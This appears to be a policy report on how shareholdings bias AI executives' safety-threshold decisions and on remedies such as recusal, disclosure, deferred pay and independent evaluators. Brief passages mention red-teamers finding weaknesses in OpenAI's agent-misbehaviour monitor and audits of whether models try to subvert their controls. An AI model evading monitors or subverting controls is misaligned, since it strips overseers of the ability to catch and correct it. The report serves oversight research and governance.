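No public record from these cases shows a chief executive overruling safety staff who had found that a model crossed a threshold. In the four cases that involved a threshold determination, there is little sign that money changed the finding. In three of those four, the doubts concern what the company did after treating the threshold as crossed. Anthropic narrowed the security standard, OpenAI interpreted a clause about safeguards in its own favour, and OpenAI later judged its protections for Astra good enough within four weeks.

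Companies mostly made their cautious decisions after a visible accident or a clear test result, while an older model was still on sale. In the recorded decisions, no company held back a profitable model for months on ambiguous evidence. Such a decision would be the strongest evidence against bias.

| Case | Threshold determination? | Main rival explanation | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Yes, rated medium | The rules allowed release anyway | Rivalry shortened the tests; no sign that it changed the result |
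| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | Ordinary product mistake | Weak evidence of bias: users' approval outweighed testers' doubts |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, treated as crossed | Trusted insiders are very hard to stop | Some evidence of bias in the safeguards, none in the finding |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes, treated as High | The clause was ambiguous | Some evidence of bias in the safeguards, none in the finding |
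| Testing before the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | No | OpenAI misjudged a new risk | A precaution that staff wanted was missing; motive unproven |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Only for the work on Astra | Self-protection and legal pressure | OpenAI accepted costly delays after accidents |
| Anthropic's training pause, August 2026 | No | Avoiding another accident before the listing | Little either way |
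| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Yes, Critical | Clear evidence, and prestige | Against bias in the finding; unsettled for the safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No | A worse product, with an older model on sale | Modest evidence against bias |
| OpenAI's postponed listing, September 2026 | No | Unsettled markets | Almost nothing about model safety |

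## Can recusal, divestment or deferred pay remove the conflict?

Professions mostly rely on the same few remedies for conflicts of interest. The person with the conflict can step out of the decision, disclose the interest, or sell it. If the interest is pay, the employer can withhold some of it until the results of the person's decisions are known. All four remedies have been tried outside AI, mostly with company directors, doctors, government officials and bankers.

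### Recusal

Recusal works well when someone without the interest can easily take over. If the ten advisers with industry ties had recused themselves from the 2005 vote on Vioxx, for example, the other 22 would have voted against the drug's return to the market.

Delaware wrote its rules on interested executives for single deals, such as a contract between a company and a firm in which one of the company's officers has a financial interest. Courts normally apply their strictest test to such deals, requiring the insiders to prove that both the bargaining and the price were fair. In March 2025 the state amended the law to give boards a surer way to protect a deal from lawsuits. *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (Noreuil, Massengill and Stanger, 2025) describes three routes. Directors with no interest in the deal can approve it if they know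 the important facts, shareholders with no interest in it can approve it, or the company can show that it was fair. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the amended law in February 2026, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2026).

None of the three routes to protection requires the interested executive to stay out of the deal. An executive may propose and negotiate it, provided the directors who approve it know about the executive's role. Altman's proposal that OpenAI invest in Helion could have qualified in this way.

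These rules do not cover a threshold determination, because it is not a deal between the company and the executive. Even if it were, the executive's shares would not count as a material interest, because the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) excludes any benefit that goes to "the corporation or the stockholders generally".

Directors of public benefit corporations have a further protection when they balance profit against the public's interests. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they meet their duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The state's Court of Chancery relied on this provision in its first ruling on such companies, about the sale of one, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues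 First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). In a listed company, only shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. For Anthropic, $2 million bought about 23,000 shares on 23 November. People whom a model might harm cannot sue under this law unless they own that many.

An AI company could still write a recusal rule into its safety framework, but it would have to choose which decisions the rule covers. Altman said that his Helion recusal covered the decision to proceed and the final terms. For a model, the equivalent would be signing the threshold determination. By then the company has already worded the threshold, chosen the tests, set the safety team's budget and set a tentative launch date. Recusal from the signing alone would remove very little of the chief executive's influence, but a chief executive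 recused from all of these decisions could hardly run the company. Anthropic assessed at least six new models in 2026, so the absence would be close to permanent.

A similar problem arose in American law with the President. Executive branch officials commit a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, if they take a substantial part in a matter that will directly and predictably affect their own finances. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2019) explains that Congress exempted the President and Vice President. An outside report that influenced the government's reading of the law had called disqualifying a president from policy decisions "inconceivable", and the Justice Department worried that disqualification would stop the President from doing things only a president can do. A chief executive's duties are easier to hand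 over, and Meta's procedure already gives threshold determinations to two other officers.

When a chief executive withdraws from a decision, the person who takes it over is likely to be a subordinate with the same interest. If Amodei withdrew, the obvious substitute would be Kaplan, who owns almost as many shares. If Altman withdrew in favour of Brockman, the decision would pass to someone with far more to lose from a fall in OpenAI's value. A subordinate with no shares would still depend on the chief executive for promotion. Delaware's definition of a disinterested director excludes anyone whose employment by an interested person would be likely to impair their judgement. In the experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, even agents paid a flat fee leaned towards their client.

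### Disclosure

Disclosure leaves the decision with the same person but lets other people take the interest into account. It takes little effort, and almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse.

In one experiment, some participants guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who had a better look at the jar suggested values to them. One group of advisers was also paid for accurate guesses, while two other groups earned money only when the guess was too high. One of those two groups told the guessers about this. Advisers who disclosed their interest exaggerated more than those who didn't. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced the guessers' earnings.

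The same researchers repeated the result with house prices in Pittsburgh. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) offered two explanations. Some advisers exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice. Others feel that disclosing the conflict frees them from the duty to be fair, and participants did judge biased advice as less unethical when it followed a disclosure. A smaller group of advisers became more restrained because they expected listeners who knew about the conflict to reject obvious exaggeration.

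Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice, one worth more than twice as much on average as the other. Some advisers gained only if the chooser took the worse die. When they recommended it without mentioning their interest, 52 per cent of choosers followed the advice. When they disclosed the interest, 81 per cent did, even though the choosers trusted the advice less, because refusing felt like calling the adviser corrupt. The effect shrank when choosers learned of the conflict from a third party, had time to think, or decided in private.

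That pressure should matter less for AI companies, because their customers and regulators don't read a system card with the chief executive watching. Anthropic's founders disclosed their holdings in a stock-market filing, which is closer to a third party's notice than to a handwritten note. A bigger problem is that a reader who knows how many shares Amodei owns still can't tell how far to discount Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 was below the threshold.

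In one of the later experiments, people did give less weight to conflicted advice when they had unconflicted advice to compare it with. But they did so only if they received both at the same time, knew which was which, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Threshold determinations seldom meet those conditions. For example, the UK institute's finding about Astra's supply-chain attacks came out after the model went on sale.

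Researchers disagree about how general the harmful effects are. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Reputation also depends on clients finding out who was wrong. AI customers soon learn whether a model writes good code, but they may never learn whether it exceeded a biological risk threshold.

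Disclosure is still worth having because the other remedies depend on it. OpenAI's board cannot ask Altman to step aside from a deal if it does not know what he owns.

### Divestment

Federal officials can sometimes keep an investment if they stay out of matters that affect it. But under federal regulations published on eCFR, an agency may forbid the investment if staying out would cover work "so central or critical" that the official could no longer do the job properly. By that test, a chief executive who had to stay out of every decision about launching models would have to sell.

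The government makes selling easier than a company could. *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, an archived page from the federal ethics office, explains that an official who must sell can defer capital gains tax by reinvesting in permitted assets, and may get a waiver only when neither selling nor stepping aside is reasonable. Henry Paulson sold nearly $500 million of Goldman Sachs shares when he became Treasury secretary in 2006. Amodei could not defer the tax. At the combined federal and California rate of about 37 per cent, he would owe nearly $8 billion on shares worth $21.2 billion. He would also be selling about a quarter as many shares as were sold in the entire listing, which would lower the price.

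Divestment removes a founder's personal gain from a launch, so even weak scruples would be enough to hold a model back. But a founder who has sold their shares also has no fortune to lose if the company collapses, and the fear of that loss would have made them more cautious about all but the largest disasters.

Selling Altman's outside investments could create a new conflict, even though they look like the easier case. In March 2026 he left Helion's board because, he wrote, "it is difficult for me to be on both boards" (Mint), but he kept his shares. Helion is a private company, so he would need to find a buyer for a stake that may be worth $4 billion, and the likeliest buyers include funds that have also invested in OpenAI. Selling to one of them would leave him owing a favor to an OpenAI investor.

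The federal test might not even cover Altman's investment in Helion, the interest that matters most in his case. It requires a direct and predictable effect on the investment, with a close causal link. A general slowdown in AI would hurt Helion only through fewer data centres and lower demand for electricity, and a lawyer could argue that this is speculative. Some ties also don't involve shares. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it was investing in Merge Labs, a brain-implant start-up that Altman helped to found. He sits on its board but, according to his spokesperson, owns none of it, so he has no shares to sell.

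### Deferred pay and clawback

Deferral means an employer awards a bonus now but pays it in instalments, and can cancel the later ones if the work turns out badly. Clawback means taking back money the employee has already received. It is harder to use, because the employer may have to sue someone who has spent the money.

British regulators have required both at banks since the financial crisis, to stop bankers collecting bonuses on loans that later fail. In October 2025 they relaxed the rules on deferral. The table, calculated from the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), shows the effect on a senior manager's £1 million bonus.

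| | Strictest old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the bank must defer | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| First deferred instalment | Year 3 | Year 1 |
| Last deferred instalment | Year 7 | Year 4 |
| Extra wait before selling deferred shares | 6 to 12 months | None |

Banks must still freeze the bonus instalments of anyone under investigation. The regulators also encourage banks to make bonuses reflect both failures and successes in risk management, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*.

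The regulators first proposed a five-year deferral for senior managers. They settled on four after the industry argued for shorter periods, and partly to help British banks compete for staff. One respondent sent figures from selected firms showing that many bad outcomes had emerged within three years. In the regulators' own analysis, fewer than half had emerged within three years and 70 per cent within four, so about three in ten would surface after the last instalment. The regulators rely on clawback and on cuts to the person's other bonuses to cover those.

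Deferring bonuses for four years would not have been enough at Merck. A bonus awarded in June 2000, when the company gave the VIGOR trial results to the FDA, would have paid out in full three months before Merck withdrew Vioxx.

Some evidence suggests that deferred pay makes bankers more careful. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal (2015) found that American banks whose chief executives held more in pensions and deferred pay, relative to their shares, were less likely to fail in the financial crisis, though more cautious executives may simply have chosen this kind of pay. Anya Kleymenova and Irem Tuna (2021) found that British banks contributed less to the risk of a wider crisis after the pay rules began, but that more of their chief executives left voluntarily. In a theoretical paper, Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp (2022) concluded that moderate deferral can help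 but that very long deferral backfires, because rewarding care with such late pay becomes too expensive for the bank.

Clawback also changes what people manipulate. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) found that when American companies adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts, their managers manipulated the accounts less and instead changed real spending, such as research budgets, to reach the same profit targets. An AI executive who could lose money for ignoring a test result might likewise stop commissioning tests that could produce a bad result.

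American stock exchanges have required clawback policies since late 2023, so Anthropic must have one. But the rule covers only pay that depended on financial results the company later had to correct, so wrongly clearing a model for release would not trigger it.

### Pay tied to safety

Some companies tie part of their executives' pay to safety. In 2024 a US government review board blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft for a breach in which Chinese hackers read American officials' emails. Microsoft then based a third of the individual-performance part of its senior leaders' bonuses on cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose from $48.5 million to $79 million, because most of it was in shares. In July 2025 hackers broke into many organisations through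 a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that the company's first repair had failed to close. One incident can't show that the bonus scheme failed, but there is little evidence that it worked.

Boeing changed its bonuses after a panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight in January 2024. In its commercial aircraft business, 60 per cent of the annual bonus now depends on safety and quality, whereas 75 per cent previously depended on financial results. But penalties for executives can be small. Dennis Muilenburg lost his job as Boeing's chief executive in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. He forfeited stock worth about $14.6 million and left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits.

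Bonuses of this kind need something to count, such as defects or injuries. A count of threshold crossings would be a bad choice, because paying executives for finding none would reward optimism and paying them for finding some would reward needless alarm. A company could instead pay for things that do not depend on whether a threshold was crossed, such as finishing the planned tests before launch and giving outside testers enough time.

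### A forfeiture rule for threshold determinations

A rule for AI could borrow parts of all these schemes. Everyone who signs a determination would be barred from selling, borrowing against or hedging their shares in the company for seven years. Within about a year, outside reviewers would compare the company's internal records with its published reasons. If they found that a signatory had ignored evidence, that person would forfeit a fixed fraction of the restricted shares to a fund outside the company.

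The definition of "ignored evidence" should cover results that the company left out, warning scores set in advance and then disregarded without a stated reason, and tests that the safety staff asked for and the executive refused. Including refused tests guards against the shift that Chan and her colleagues found. The penalty should be smaller if the company reopens a determination itself, since otherwise a signatory who learns of new evidence has a reason to hide it.

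The lock-up may do more good than the forfeiture. If Amodei could sell next month, a delay that knocked 2 per cent off the share price would cost him about $420 million. If he has to wait seven years, he need only worry about the lasting loss. For the four weeks of lost sales in the earlier example, that would be about 0.07 per cent of his stake, or $15 million. This helps only if most of the fall is temporary. If the delay let a rival take Anthropic's customers for good, the shares would still be worth less when the lock-up ended.

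The forfeiture has to outweigh whatever loss remains from a delay. Let *d* be the fraction of the shares' value that a delay would cost, and *r* the chance that reviewers catch a signatory who ignored evidence. The penalty deters a signatory who cares only about money if the fraction of the stake at risk is larger than *d*/*r*. With a 2 per cent loss and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the threshold is a fifth of the stake, or about $4.2 billion for Amodei. If the lasting loss is only 0.07 per cent, the threshold falls below 1 per cent of the stake. But if reviewers catch fewer than one case in fifty, even forfeiting the whole stake would not outweigh a 2 per cent loss, so frequent, well-informed reviews matter more than severe penalties.

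Because the review examines what the signatories knew, it can take place before any disaster. This addresses harm that occurs after the shares are unlocked or that nobody can trace to a particular model. It helps less if a disaster ruins the company, because the signatories would then be forfeiting worthless shares. Holding the deposit in government bonds would preserve a penalty after the company's collapse. Even so, Amodei's whole stake is about 0.04 per cent of the $50 trillion loss in the example of five million deaths. No penalty on one person can match a loss of that size, so the rule has to work by making a wrong determination less likely.

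The rule would also miss sincere bias. Anthropic published the plant-biology results that counted against Mythos 5 and explained why it discounted them. A reviewer might find the reasons weak but could hardly say that anyone had ignored the evidence. If the rule instead penalized weighing the evidence wrongly, signatories would risk billions over an honest disagreement and would probably declare every doubtful model over the threshold.

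A founder who already owns billions is the hardest person to bind. Anthropic could hold back Amodei's entire salary and bonus without changing his incentives much, so any lock-up has to cover the shares he already owns. Delaware law does not let a company restrict the transfer of existing shares unless their holders agree or vote for the restriction. Anthropic's founders accepted a one-year lock-up to get the company listed, so they might agree to a longer one if large investors or a regulator insisted. Altman has hardly anything to lock up, because he has a small salary and no direct OpenAI shares, and JPMorgan would have the first claim on the start-up shares he has pledged to it.

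Deferred pay suits a hired manager better. A 2 per cent fall in Alphabet's shares would cost Pichai about $16 million. Alphabet could defer an eighth of his current pay package, and that eighth would be worth about $86 million at most. A one-in-five chance of losing $86 million is an expected loss of about $17 million, slightly more than the loss on his shares. But Google DeepMind's framework does not specify whether Pichai has any part in the decision.

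## Does it help to have someone else decide whether a threshold is crossed?

Changing a chief executive's pay does little to prevent a sincere misreading of the evidence, and a subordinate who makes the decision for them usually has the same interests. People outside the company could take part instead. They might only run tests and give the company the results. They might publish their own finding, which the company would have to answer in public. Or their finding might bind the company, as a regulator's refusal to approve a drug binds its maker.

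Most arrangements in AI let outsiders test models or publish their findings. Only the European Union can overrule a developer, and it can do so only once a model is on the market.

| Arrangement | Status in late November 2026 | What the outsiders may do |
|---|---|---|
| US and UK government institutes | Voluntary agreements | Test models; the UK institute also publishes |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Test; publish only with Anthropic's approval |
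| METR at Anthropic | Six staff inside the company | Publish, subject to narrow redactions |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Pilots agreed on 16 November | Publish, within agreed limits |
| White House accord | Signed in September; voluntary | Audit safety controls |
| Illinois audits | Due from 2028 | Audit large developers |
| EU AI Office | Enforcement powers since August | Order a company to restrict or withdraw a model |

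### Outsiders who test

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them, but the company still makes those claims and decides whether a threshold is crossed.

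Outside testers find problems that companies miss. METR's *Updates* reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents, and found several new weaknesses. A company can still discount a bad result, as Anthropic did with the plant-biology exercise. Outside testing can reduce bias in the evidence, but the company still decides how much evidence is enough.

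### Outsiders who publish

Anthropic began to keep Amodei's promise of outside evaluators in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may dispute them publicly, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

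METR had much weaker terms earlier in the year. OpenAI's legal staff had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) of the company's August risk report, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The terms of outside review are still weak for biological weapons, where Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 was closest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing that part of the August report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

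Under an agreement that predates the embedded evaluators, METR has also checked a borderline determination about the twofold speed-up in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In August Anthropic wrote that early signs pointed to a less than twofold speed-up. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the unredacted report, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it "plausible" that the company had already crossed the threshold.

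Four METR researchers then estimated the speed-up for October at about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Their access made a difference, because METR got 1.9 on Anthropic's index by including unreleased models, compared with the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in a recent system card, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. But Ajeya Cotra, another METR employee, read the October findings as showing that it now had, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Evaluators without shares can still disagree about a borderline result, but their disagreement at least lets the public see that it is borderline, which a company's single verdict may hide.

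On 10 November, five days after METR's reports came out, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not observed the doubling in current models. METR may deserve some credit, since its researchers had been asking questions inside the company since August. But Anthropic had already warned investors on 2 November, before the reports, that it might soon meet the threshold.

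The declaration also placed little burden on Anthropic. At this threshold, its policy calls for measures such as recording critical development work and using AI to watch for insider threats, while the more demanding steps are only recommendations for the whole industry. Investors may have liked the news. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. So its willingness to declare this threshold crossed is poor evidence of what it would do if a declaration threatened its sales.

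### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed its agreements on the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may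 reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than it had proposed. Transluce, another evaluation group, will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The pilots are short, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may interview. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed also called the terms a retreat from the pledge. They may have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support much of their complaint.

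None of the pilots assesses whether a model has reached one of OpenAI's danger levels. The closest is a second study that Transluce plans to run for about eight weeks in early 2027, on how test results inform release decisions. It could show whether OpenAI treats reassuring and alarming results alike.

### Audits and binding orders

American states are moving towards compulsory audits, with Illinois due to require them from 2028. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 bill SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors.

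Audits usually check whether a company followed its own procedures. An auditor could discover that staff had skipped a planned test, or that nobody had recorded why they disregarded a warning score. Such findings would help enforce California's SB 53. But an auditor who finds that staff followed the procedure has no reason to reconsider a close judgement. The White House accord adds an outside auditor and a board committee, and no court can enforce it.

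The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents from the makers of the most capable models and appoint independent experts to test those models. If it finds a serious EU-wide risk, it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can also seek fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic's revenue over the year to September was about $35 billion, so the largest fine it could face would be about $1 billion, roughly the cost of a four-week delay in the earlier example. Losing the European market would be a much larger penalty.

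Companies don't need the Office's permission to launch, however. The company first decides whether a threshold is crossed, and the Office relies heavily on what the company reports. An outsider who intervenes after a launch can limit the damage from a chatbot that gives bad advice, but may be too late if someone has already stolen the model or used it to design a weapon.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' company

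Anthropic has also tried to protect its decisions from investors by giving power over its board to people with no financial stake. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds a single special share that carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders hold another special share, through a company called Founder LLC, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Amodei cannot use it alone (Financial Express).

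The structure deals well with a chief executive's fear of losing the job over a long delay. It does much less when the chief executive wants to release a model that disinterested people would hold back. The trustees have no vote on whether a threshold has been crossed. To intervene, they would have to learn of the problem, decide it was serious enough, and replace directors, who could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The model might be released before they finished. The trust probably has its influence through the kind of directors it appoints, since the board must approve changes to the wording of thresholds.

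Mowshowitz reads the filing as also letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees vote on such special matters through another class of share, allotted almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. That gives most weight to people who have promised away part of their personal gain, although donors may also want the share price to rise. If enough founders leave, the trust gains control, but until then insiders hold the final check on the trustees. Those insiders have more of their own wealth at stake than most of the outside investors the structure protects the company from.

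Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI can halt a model's release even when the company's thresholds would allow it. Outsiders do not know whether the committee had a part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on outside auditors comes from factories in India. Since the 1990s, the state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

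The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half the plants, picked at random, could not choose their own auditors. The researchers assigned them auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians checked some of the readings by repeating them soon afterwards, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The researchers also sent their own teams to measure pollution in both groups.

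Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. This held when the researchers compared the same audit firm's work under both systems, so the new rules changed auditors' behaviour without the regulator having to find more honest people.

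Plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is about the difference between ranking 50th and 42nd out of 100 plants, counting from the cleanest. Most of the cut came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator could close them. Honest auditing might have reduced pollution less if nobody had been able to act on the reports.

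The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Repeat checks would be the hardest to copy in AI. A second team can measure a chimney again and expect much the same answer, and it can rerun an automated test, but it can't easily repeat a judgement about whether a model could replace a virologist. The auditors in Gujarat were also mostly falsifying numbers, whereas a threshold determination may be biased even if every number in it is correct.

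Random assignment and central payment would be easier to copy. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and a body they did not control could assign evaluators at random and pay them the same fee whatever the result. At present Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. METR takes no fee, so money matters less in its case, but the need for access could influence an evaluator as a fee does. A central body would therefore need a legal right to send its evaluators into the companies.

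### Boards that can recommend stopping a trial

In large drug trials, a small group of doctors and statisticians, usually called a data and safety monitoring board, examines the results as they come in. The company does not see which patients received the drug. The board agrees in advance how large a difference in deaths would be alarming, and can recommend stopping the trial. The company formally decides whether to stop, but a refusal would be hard to defend to a regulator or a court.

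In December 2006, an independent board recommended that Pfizer stop a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug on which the company had spent about $800 million. Pfizer's chief executive had praised the drug to investors that same week. The board reported 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among the others, in a trial of about 15,000 people. A split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug within a day, and its shares fell by about a tenth.

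Pfizer's managers had little chance to interpret the deaths in their own favour, because the first clear account they received came with a recommendation. In the lawsuit experiment by Babcock and colleagues, people who read the evidence before learning their side judged it more evenly, which suggests why this helps. An AI company could copy the arrangement cheaply. A panel whose members own no shares in the company would set the warning scores, see the most important test results before the chief executive, and send its recommendation along with the data. If the panel advised against release, the company could still go ahead, but it would have to reject a written recommendation.

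Boards can fail too. The safety board for the VIGOR trial of Vioxx saw an excess of heart problems in late 1999 and let the trial continue. National Public Radio later reported that the chairman's family owned about $73,000 of Merck shares. The board also had respectable reasons to continue, since the trial was nearly over and naproxen, the comparison drug, might have been protecting patients' hearts. A panel for AI would have even more doubtful evidence, because it could not count deaths.

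### Objections

Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may soften what they write. METR is funded by donations, with about $71 million of commitments in the six months to August, but it relies on AI companies for the access and computing credits its research needs, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, for example by holding none of its shares and taking none of its funding (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*). But Anthropic's founders have pledged a large sum to charity, and a safety non-profit could hope to receive some of it.

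METR has nonetheless criticised companies that give it access. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. This is reassuring about METR, but nobody can count the findings that a dependent evaluator decided not to pursue. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, because an evaluator could publish a harsh report without risking future access.

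Delay is a more serious problem if outsiders must agree before a launch. METR's study at Anthropic took 11 weeks. If a finished model earning $37 million a day, as in the earlier example, had to wait that long, Anthropic would lose about $2.8 billion in sales. But much of the work can start before training ends, and METR has assessed several models shortly before their release. The company would need the full 11 weeks only when the result was close, which is also when a second opinion is most useful.

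An outsider with a veto might also be too cautious, since the public would blame it for a disaster but seldom for a useful model that arrived late. In the earlier decision model, the cut-off was 1 per cent for a disinterested person and 23 per cent for the most conflicted executive. It would be 0.2 per cent for an inspector who felt only a fifth of the harm from delay. On those assumptions, the inspector holds back some models that should be released, while the executive releases many that should be held back. If wrongly clearing a model were only slightly worse than delaying one, the inspector's caution would do more harm than the executive's leniency.

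Few people outside the companies know enough to judge their models. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each METR evaluator. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but banks get whole teams, with decades of practice behind them. The field is also close-knit. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. METR has to take the marriage into account when it assesses OpenAI, but it is not evidence of misconduct.

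Even a mediocre evaluator can help if it can make a company's determinations stricter but not looser. If a company wrongly clears half of the models that have crossed a threshold, and the evaluator catches only a third of those mistakes, the share wrongly cleared falls from 50 to 33 per cent. The evaluator would also cause some needless delays, which the company could reduce by showing it better evidence.

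Secrecy does the most damage when outsiders' only power is to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would hand rivals a roadmap. The concern about rivals is a strong reason, since faster rivals would increase the danger, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the redaction it explains.

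A body that can make binding decisions has less need to publish its evidence. Drug regulators read trade secrets every day, and their refusal to approve a drug takes effect whether or not the public sees the file. Giving more people access does make leaks more likely. Attackers stole one of METR's keys to publicly available AI models this year and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Inspectors could reduce this risk by working on the company's own machines, as METR's staff at Anthropic do.

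Outside approval can also blur who is responsible. A company might take more risks if it could point to an evaluator's signature after an accident, and the evaluator could reply that it saw only what the company showed it. SB 813 would have created part of this problem by giving certified developers a defence in court. The remedy is for the company and the outsiders to publish separate findings, with the company's under the name of the person who made it. The stricter finding would govern until the two agreed. Outside approval would be an added condition for release, but the company would keep all its duties and remain liable for any harm.
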